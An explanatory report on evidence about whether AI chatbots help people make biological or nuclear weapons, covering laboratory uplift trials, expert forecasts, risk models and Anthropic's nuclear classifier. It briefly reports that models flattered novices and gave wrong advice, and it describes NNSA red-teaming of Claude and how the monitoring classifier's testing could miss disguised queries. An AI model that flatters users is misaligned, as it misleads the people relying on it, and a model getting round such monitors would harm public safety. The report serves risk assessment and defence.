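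The AI group did better on most of the intermediate results. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA.

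Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after the trial, having seen how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Amodei had suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success by then. Given the estimated range, tripling looks unlikely for the average laboratory task in this trial, but doubling remains possible.

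### What the low completion rates mean

Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, which made any difference between the groups very hard to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent to finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. Specialists and superforecasters had also expected more people to finish and AI to help more. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

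People who describe the trial as proof that AI doesn't help beginners are therefore overstating the result. A fairer summary is that AI did not enable many beginners to do the whole sequence. This matters because some of the warnings describe a change of that size.

The low success rates also suggest that the work is hard. More than nine in ten participants failed, even though they had a working laboratory, supplies, safety training and no reason to hide. They did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task. All of this would be harder for a lone attacker.

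In other respects, a real attacker might do better. The participants could work and study only during the sessions, about 156 hours in all. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their experiment to a model. Someone obsessed with the project could spend years on it and learn to use the tools properly.

One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, says the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The organiser adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them, but values the trial for showing how often beginners succeed without AI, which specialists had argued about for years. With that baseline, specialists could tell that something important had changed if AI raised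 completion from 6 to 21 per cent in a later trial.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a similar but smaller pilot. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, some with a reasoning model and some with the internet alone. The AI group did slightly better, but ten people are too few to tell a real benefit from luck. A pilot like this is mainly useful for working out how to run a bigger study.

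The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported better results for beginners who use AI. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with people using only the internet. AISI also writes that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed.

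This statement is hard to evaluate because the report omits the laboratory studies' success rates and how people performed without AI. In Active Site's study, some participants also succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and others did so without it. Hong and colleagues did not find that heavier users of AI did better at growing cells. Where heavy users do succeed more often, this may be because motivated people both ask more questions and work harder.

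### Why beginners do so much better on a computer

In the same month as the Active Site results, a team led by Scale AI and SecureBio published a trial with a very different outcome. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Some tasks involved answering exam questions and others writing code, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Participants with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the models' answers.

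Beginners got about 5 per cent of answers right without AI and just over 17 per cent with it. That is roughly three and a half times as many, though they still got most answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with AI averaged 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for beginners without AI and 22 per cent for expert virologists.

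Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare them. The comparison may overstate how well the beginners did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Most of the written answers also came from ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. But the gap between working with and without AI is too large for these weaknesses to explain.

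The only test on which AI didn't help was a long virology design task, for which the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper describing the method. People without AI scored 58 per cent and people with AI 53 per cent, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding the paper would normally have been a large part of the work. If so, Götting is right that public information can still be hard to find, and sceptics are right that AI adds less once a person has found it. The result is uncertain because the researchers made mistakes in setting the task and the models refused some requests.

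The models on their own often did better than beginners using them. On one test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, while beginners with AI managed 25 per cent. The beginners were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. Wrong answers matter more in a laboratory than in an exam, because a beginner may spend a week on an experiment that could never have worked.

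Something like that seems to have happened in Cambridge. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the Active Site participants' notebooks and chats, concentrating on the DNA task. Participants first had to work out which of the supplied pieces belonged together, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though the others had lacked the manual skill for the lab work.

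Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces, both right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, about twice the rate based on the original count. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 went wrong before manual skill could have made a difference, and the models had often given bad advice in the chats. The other 17 failures happened at the bench, so practical skill still mattered.

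The people who chose correctly may have been more capable, so we can't assume that the rest would have done as well with better advice. Even so, the finding weakens the usual reading of the trial. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the people without AI learned to do it. Choosing DNA fragments needs no manual skill, but people with AI got it wrong about half the time. Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often produced incorrect sequences. Sceptics therefore overestimated how much a lack of tacit knowledge held people back and underestimated the effect of the chatbots' wrong answers.

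Participants with access to AI seem to have noticed its limits. Between the second and eighth weeks, they came to think less of its help, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. YouTube predates these chatbots, and watching someone perform a manual skill is a good way to learn it.

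### Trials with newer models

Better models should help the beginners more if bad advice held them back, but much less if they lacked manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and handle badly worded questions better. That is a reason to expect greater uplift in a new trial, but nobody appears to have published one in which beginners use 2026 models in a real laboratory.

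The delay has partly practical causes. METR says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests in between, and thinks a shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money.

The newest evidence comes mostly from testing models on their own, without beginners using them. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results from routine experiments. These tasks are closer to daily laboratory work than an exam is, because real results are often messy, but they don't measure what a person does with the interpretation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner,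 2026) describes another test from that month, in which GPT-6.2 Astra tried to carry out laboratory work on harmless organisms by itself in a simulation. If models could reliably direct laboratory robots, an attacker's lack of manual skill would matter less. In February 2026 Transformer reported that many laboratory tasks were still too complex to automate fully.

### Why many specialists worry more about trained users

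Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about people with skills and resources than about beginners. They thought a disgruntled virologist with a chatbot was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same one.

The trials suggest that the user's training matters. A trained person can ask a precise question and recognise a wrong answer, which is why Chan and colleagues think even basic university training in biology may be enough to make AI more useful. A virologist might lose five minutes to a mistake that delayed an Active Site participant by a week. According to Transformer, AI generally sped up experts' work in exercises that Google and Anthropic ran with newer models, but it tended to confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor judgement.

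Trained people also start much closer to success, so doubling an expert's chances adds far more danger than doubling a beginner's. There are far fewer experts, and very few of them wish anyone harm, but a state programme or a scientist with a grievance already has most of what a beginner lacks.

Direct evidence about experts comes only from written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, people with doctorates appeared to gain more from AI than students did. In 2026 Anthropic had 33 biologists with doctorates write virology protocols and plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those who used AI, including Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. Anthropic's September 2026 report on suspicious use of Claude, which the physician Gounder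 (2026) discusses in *Anthropic report*, also concerned scientists rather than beginners.

Specialists worry most about experts using AI, but no published trial seems to have tested experts with and without it in a laboratory. METR explains that such a trial would be harder to run than one with beginners because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is to make something new, and the results might themselves be dangerous.

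Sceptics also argue that good virologists can already do a lot without AI. In 2017 scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from DNA ordered from a company. A chatbot could help such experts work faster, but it wouldn't give them a new ability. To raise the danger much, AI would have to help experts do something they can't do now, as the design tools might.

### Reactions to viruses designed with AI

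When researchers announced in September 2025 that they had used Evo models to design working bacteriophages, biologists were impressed and uneasy. Craig Venter, who led the creation of some of the first organisms with laboratory-made DNA, told MIT Technology Review that the method looked like faster trial and error. He also said that anyone doing the same with smallpox or anthrax would cause "grave concerns".

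Both reactions are reasonable. The researchers made roughly 300 designs to get 16 working viruses, so the AI was unreliable, though it succeeded much more often than random changes to a genome would have. They had left viruses that infect humans out of the models' training data. The bacteriophage they started from has one of the smallest genomes of any virus. They could also test hundreds of designs safely by seeing which ones killed bacteria in a dish. Nobody has an equally quick and harmless way to test how a new virus would spread among people.

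This work is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could help a beginner, because trained scientists did it with specialised tools. It matters more for the claim that AI could help experts design worse pathogens. A designer can make many changes to a virus at once, whereas natural evolution changes it a little at a time. Most design tools are free to download. The experts Transformer interviewed doubted that even the best virologists could yet design a highly lethal, contagious virus that spreads undetected. Manheim was not sure how far off that was and called the uncertainty "very, very worrying."

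## How likely do specialists think an AI-assisted epidemic is?

Trials can measure whether AI helps a beginner grow cells or assemble DNA. The chance of an epidemic also depends on how many people would try to start one, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread. Researchers have hardly any data on these points, so they have asked specialists and experienced forecasters for their judgement. Most of the figures are for all human-caused epidemics, including ones in which AI plays no part. The only sign of AI's contribution is how much the figures rise when forecasters assume that AI has become more capable.

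### The 2025 forecasts

The largest study of this kind is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts but usually no special knowledge of the subject. Both groups estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would occur in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

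The researchers then described thirteen abilities that AI might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the exam about practical laboratory problems. If AI could do that, the median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 1.5 per cent. Some of the other abilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

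Most participants expected AI to acquire these abilities between 2030 and 2040. When the researchers and SecureBio ran the virology test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also acquired a second ability, answering long questions about biological threats.

The discovery that an existing chatbot could pass the test is a reason to think that the risk is higher, but it does not follow that the experts' estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5 per cent. When they gave that figure, they were imagining a world in which AI passed the test years earlier than they expected, and they may have pictured an AI that was far more capable in other ways too. The chatbot's result is therefore also a reason to think that passing the test is a weaker sign of danger than they had supposed.

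Later evidence favours the second reading. After o3's result was public, the institute put nearly the same question to another group of 77 people, and the median was again 0.3 per cent. The groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but if specialists' estimates had risen fivefold, the second median should have been at least somewhat higher.

In the 2025 study, the median expert put the chance of an epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This is also hard to reconcile with the slightly higher figure for a good exam result, because making a virus is much closer to carrying out an attack. Perhaps the experts took the exam as a sign of broad ability, or the medians may be too rough for small differences to be meaningful.

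The experts thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if two sets of measures were in place. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models off the open internet and make them hard to trick into giving dangerous answers. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The estimate assumes that governments adopt the rules, and such rules wouldn't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

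The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 59 per cent of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. Some ran leading molecular biology laboratories, while others worked at think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Workshop attendees probably take the danger more seriously than the average biologist.

### Why the same figure can sound negligible or alarming

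If the risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a year, it is about 14 per cent, or one in seven. These figures assume that the risk stays the same every year. The experts gave estimates only for 2028, and the risk would probably change as AI and the defences against it improved.

Someone considering only their own safety can reasonably call an annual risk of 0.3 per cent negligible. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, so the risk to any one person would be roughly one in 27 million a year. A health minister has to consider the whole population, for which 0.3 per cent means an average of at least 300 deaths a year. If the epidemic killed 20 million people, roughly the number of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, the average would be 60,000. In almost every year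 there would be no such deaths, which makes it easy to put off spending on prevention.

Whether the change in risk is given as a ratio or a difference also affects how large it seems. In July 2025, TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could now be "five times more likely than they were just a year ago". The same forecasts imply that the chance of avoiding such an epidemic in 2028 falls from 99.7 to 98.5 per cent, which sounds like very little. Both are arithmetically correct, but TIME's wording changed the experts' claim, because they had compared two imagined versions of 2028, not 2025 with 2024.

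### How forecasters did on a question with an answer

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2028, but the institute could check predictions on a related question, the results of Active Site's laboratory trial with beginners. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted, before the results came in, what share of beginners would complete all three core tasks.

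| Median forecast | With the internet only | With the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners, and they were less wrong about AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is at first, or they may have been thinking of students with a supervisor to ask. The result counts against the idea that laboratory experience makes people doubt what beginners can do there.

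Chance could explain some of the gap between the groups because there were so few virologists. The virologists' forecast for beginners with AI was 40 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for everyone else, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the answers, superforecasters still had the lowest forecast and virologists the highest in more than three-quarters of the samples. The ranking is therefore fairly believable, but it rests on a single trial.

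Forecasters have therefore made large errors about AI and biology in both directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did. Overestimating how closely AI's test performance tracks its usefulness in the laboratory would explain both errors.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

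There are good reasons why such a surprising result changed people's minds so little. The trial tested beginners with models from mid-2025, while the question concerned 2028 and anyone who might cause an outbreak, including experts and states. The definition also covered accidental laboratory leaks, and the trial had no bearing on those.

The opposite result would not have changed the forecasters' estimates much either. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3 per cent. They therefore expect a tenfold rise in beginners' success, from 5 to 50 per cent, to make an outbreak only about four times as likely. They evidently think other obstacles, or a lack of people who want to start an epidemic, would still prevent most attacks.

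They did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of beginners with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These figures may be too low. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

The medians also don't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. Over ten years, those figures amount to chances of about one in 2,000 and one in ten. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, and seeing other people's answers can increase agreement without improving accuracy.

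### A model of lone attackers

Another way to estimate the risk is to split an attack into stages and put a number on each. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by one to five people. The model starts with the number of people who have a given level of education and enough money. It multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would lead to an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Multiplying the result by the average death toll of such an epidemic gives the expected deaths.

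Righetti estimates a 0.15 per cent chance of such an epidemic each year without further help from AI. The estimate rises to about 1 per cent if AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers produce a satisfactory plan. Active Site's results suggest that the models of mid-2025 were far from enabling that many more people to make such a virus.

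In the model, AI multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by eleven but the risk by only seven, because most of the newly able people are not trained biologists and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that they become twice as likely to try once the work looks easier. If AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only a little further, to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because each epidemic would kill more people.

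The margins of error are very wide. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher estimate runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own numbers, with medians of 0.1 per cent before the improvement in AI and 0.6 per cent after it. These numbers are not independent confirmation, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first, which probably drew their answers towards it. Some reviewers still disagreed so strongly about individual stages that their ranges did not overlap.

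Righetti's model does not independently confirm the institute's survey, because Righetti helped write the survey study and used its answers as evidence for several stages of the model. The model also covers a different set of epidemics than the survey does. It leaves out those caused by states, larger groups or accidents, but counts smaller epidemics.

### Earlier and broader surveys

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast global dangers and tried to change each other's minds. It ended just before the release of ChatGPT, so it is useful mainly as a record of what people thought before chatbots entered the debate. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median superforecaster saw a 0.8 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least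 a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median biological risk expert saw a 3 per cent chance.

The groups disagreed far more about extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. Superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause it at 0.01 per cent, and the experts at 1 per cent. Judging by these medians, the experts thought that roughly one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in eighty. They therefore disagreed much more about whether a terrible epidemic could kill almost everyone than about whether one would happen.

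Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey, so the median was a single person's answer. The institute's team said it had recruited partly through groups concerned with human extinction, and that its experts were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference. The experts' median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, which is hard to reconcile with their overall estimates of the risk. Williams suggests that they may not have connected those estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or that they had other causes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

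*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. In late 2025, 272 AI experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations took no further precautions.

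The AI experts' estimates cover more than epidemics, so they don't show that AI experts think an epidemic is dozens of times likelier than biologists do. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. The study also grouped biological weapons with cyberattacks and other weapons, so an expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give a high figure without expecting any epidemic. Its results are averages, which a few very high answers can pull upwards, whereas the institute reports medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

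The institute's own panel of AI experts gave lower figures for a much worse outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progressed slowly and 1 per cent if it progressed rapidly. The panel also considered disasters with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which its members most often expected to come from cyberattacks and from errors in power grids and other vital systems. They less often expected them to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents.

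In late 2025, an online forecasting crowd run by RAND was less reassuring, giving a 7 per cent chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*). That is a little under 2 per cent a year, but the question also covered diseases of animals and plants.

### What the figures are worth when attacks are so rare

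Forecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before. According to Williams, there is no suspected case of a biological weapon killing 100,000 people. This is reassuring, but it is compatible with very different levels of risk. The table shows the chance of no such epidemic in the eighty years since the Second World War, assuming a constant yearly risk.

| Yearly chance | Chance of at least one in ten years | Chance of none in eighty years |
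|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.6% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 30% |

Even if the risk of such an epidemic were 1.5 per cent a year, eighty years without one would not be very surprising. We can use the historical record to rule out a risk of, say, 10 per cent a year, but not to tell whether 0.005 per cent or 1 per cent is closer to the truth. A few more years won't settle the question either, because all of these forecasts will look about equally good if 2028 passes without an epidemic.

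Possible accidents make the historical rate of human-caused epidemics harder to estimate. Some scientists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977 came from a laboratory, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. Counting even one of these as human-caused gives a starting estimate of about one in eighty years, or 1.25 per cent a year, which is four times the median expert's baseline. Experts may therefore disagree about the risk of future epidemics partly because they disagree about what caused past ones.

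We might learn more from failed and abandoned attempts than from successful attacks, but the public record of them is incomplete. Righetti gives the example of ricin, a poison made from castor beans. The United States has had about eight public incidents this century, or one every three years, but some specialists thought the true number of attempts was more than ten a year. If so many attempts with a fairly simple poison can go unrecorded, the public record is a poor guide to how many people would like to start an epidemic. Righetti considers this number the hardest part of the model to improve, though governments may have secret information that would help.

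Superforecasters' good record only partly resolves these problems. They earned it mostly on questions whose answers were known within a year or so, and Williams notes that nobody knows whether the skill carries over to longer periods. They came closest in the laboratory trial, which is a reason to give their estimates some extra weight, but predicting how many students will finish a set of tasks is very different from judging whether a risk is one in 300 or one in 3,000.

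The estimates are more useful for comparing policies than for measuring the size of the danger. Someone who thinks the experts' figures are five times too high can still learn from them that DNA screening and safeguards on AI models seem to work well together. Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. That advice is sensible if the model is roughly right, but such moderate measures would hardly be enough if the risk were 13 per cent a year, the top of the model's range.

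Because experts are scarce, some researchers now propose using language models to estimate risks in their place. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, mentions early trials in which models produced consistent and believable estimates of cybersecurity risks. Workshop participants were interested but wary, because there are so few real outcomes to check such estimates against. Comparing them with human experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem, since the experts disagree so much with each other.

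## Why do nuclear specialists doubt that a chatbot could help someone build a bomb?

Nuclear specialists doubt that a chatbot could help someone build a bomb mainly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. Much of the public argument has instead been about whether chatbots might reveal dangerous knowledge. That argument has centred on a filter that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

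### Anthropic's nuclear filter

In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get Claude to reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at the agency, said there was "a national security imperative" to find out whether AI could produce dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic did not publish the results.

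After a year of tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as benign or concerning. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was already monitoring some of Claude's conversations and had been 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing.

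That figure comes from a test on more than 300 invented prompts. Anthropic used these instead of real ones to protect its users' privacy, a spokesperson told FedScoop (*Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it got 96.2 per cent of all the prompts right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first reported the opposite error, that the tool had mistaken harmless conversations for harmful ones, but Axios later corrected the story.

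About 73 per cent of the test prompts must have been harmful, because every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, and the mistakes made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts but 3.8 per cent of all prompts. Among real users, by contrast, almost everyone who mentions nuclear matters is presumably a student, a patient, an engineer or someone who has just read the news.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when dangerous conversations are very rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have a million conversations with a chatbot about nuclear matters and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.999 per cent accurate but useless. A filter that caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations would find nine or ten. But if it also flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a thousand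 would be correct. Even if it flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for each dangerous conversation it caught.

The usefulness of such a filter therefore depends heavily on how often it flags harmless conversations, and Anthropic's test could not measure this well. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that flags 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

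The classifier raised some false alarms once it was monitoring real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing them. Anthropic says that a second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. This arrangement is sensible, because a first filter can raise many false alarms without much harm if a later check removes them. But Anthropic doesn't report how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those were dangerous. Its one example of a success involves its own testers, who didn't know that the classifier was running. Their prompts were deliberately suspicious, which made them easier to catch than a spy who disguised the purpose of the questions.

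### The charge of "security theater"

Gault (2025), *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a Wired story published in October 2025, asked whether Anthropic's nuclear filter would work. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, called Anthropic's promise that Claude wouldn't help build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to block.

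This argument is strong when applied to classified information. The basic principles of nuclear weapons are public, but governments keep critical design details classified. A model without those details can only guess at them, and a confident wrong guess would hinder a bomb-maker, as wrong DNA sequences hindered the beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial.

This argument is weaker as a reason to think a model could give no help at all. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond non-state groups, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device from public information. A chatbot can find and explain that information without access to secrets. It might also work out things that no single document contains. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons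 Proliferation*, say the view that models can't go beyond existing knowledge is weakening, because models have produced new mathematical proofs and proposed new chemical reaction mechanisms. But a computer can check a proof, whereas a weapon designer would need experiments or classified data to know whether a new design was right.

NNSA's specialists could probably settle much of this, because they know the secrets and have seen Claude's answers. But they can't publish an answer and confirm it was correct without revealing the secret. Outsiders don't know what the testers asked, whether Claude told them anything worrying, or which signs are on the agency's list. The agency may have found a serious problem, or it may have helped build the filter only as a precaution. By contrast, anyone can read how many beginners in the Active Site trial managed to grow cells, and argue about what the result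 means.

The partnership came into doubt on 27 February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute about military uses of Claude (PBS (2026), *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Department of Energy, which includes the NNSA, was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem (2026), *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). If the department ended the partnership, Anthropic would lose the help of the people best able to judge whether its filter was screening for the right things.

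### Why scarce material matters more than knowledge

Khlaaf doubts that Claude has any secret information. Many nuclear specialists are sceptical for a different reason. Even with flawless physics advice from a chatbot, a bomb-maker would still need nuclear material, which governments keep in facilities with armed guards, fortified barriers and protected computer systems. These defences are layered and independent, so breaching one does not open the rest, and they are strictest for the material that is easiest to turn into a weapon.

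Even the AI industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has published an assessment that takes this view. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) says the main obstacle is access to "high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". It suggests that testing and strengthening the security of nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do. Anthropic co-founded the Forum and, when it announced the classifier, said it would share its approach with the other members. If the Forum is right, even a perfect classifier would mainly limit access to knowledge, which is a smaller obstacle than getting the material.

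*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, used interviews, a workshop and a survey to gather specialists' views on how AI might help at each stage of making a weapon. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. Most thought AI could help with simulations and design if it had good data, and perhaps with running an enrichment plant more efficiently. They expected much less help with the most specialised parts of a weapon. Bajema and Zarka sum up the nuclear findings as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI might speed up an existing programme but would not make it possible for newcomers to build a weapon.

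The study also explains why the biological claim meets less doubt. Biotechnology is a large commercial industry, and many of the tools that companies use to develop medicines could also serve an attacker, who could buy much of the equipment openly. Nuclear technology has far fewer commercial uses, governments regulate it more tightly, and it changes more slowly. Pathogens also multiply by themselves, but uranium doesn't, and enriching it takes a large plant and supplies that governments watch.

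Some doubts apply to both nuclear and biological weapons. Several experts told Bajema and Zarka that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. Others pointed out that terrorists usually prefer methods they already know, and that conventional weapons are easier to get and control.

These assessments are less independent of each other than they look. The Forum's paper and Lackner and Kara's report describe the same series of workshops in 2025, which the Forum paid for. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which held the workshops, also published Bajema and Zarka's study. The assessments are expert judgements, not experimental results, and experts on biology were badly wrong about what beginners could do in a laboratory. But the argument that nuclear material is scarce depends less on such judgements than the biological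 argument does, because it doesn't require predicting how good chatbots will become at physics.

These doubts depend on nuclear material staying out of reach, and AI might help someone steal it. At the workshops, nuclear and AI specialists were most concerned that a model could gather scattered public documents about nuclear sites and draw conclusions that few people would have the time or skill to reach. They expected AI to help more with choosing a target and planning than with the attack itself, since thieves would still have to get inside. Some noted that older software could also sift through large amounts of data, so it was unclear how much the newest models would add.

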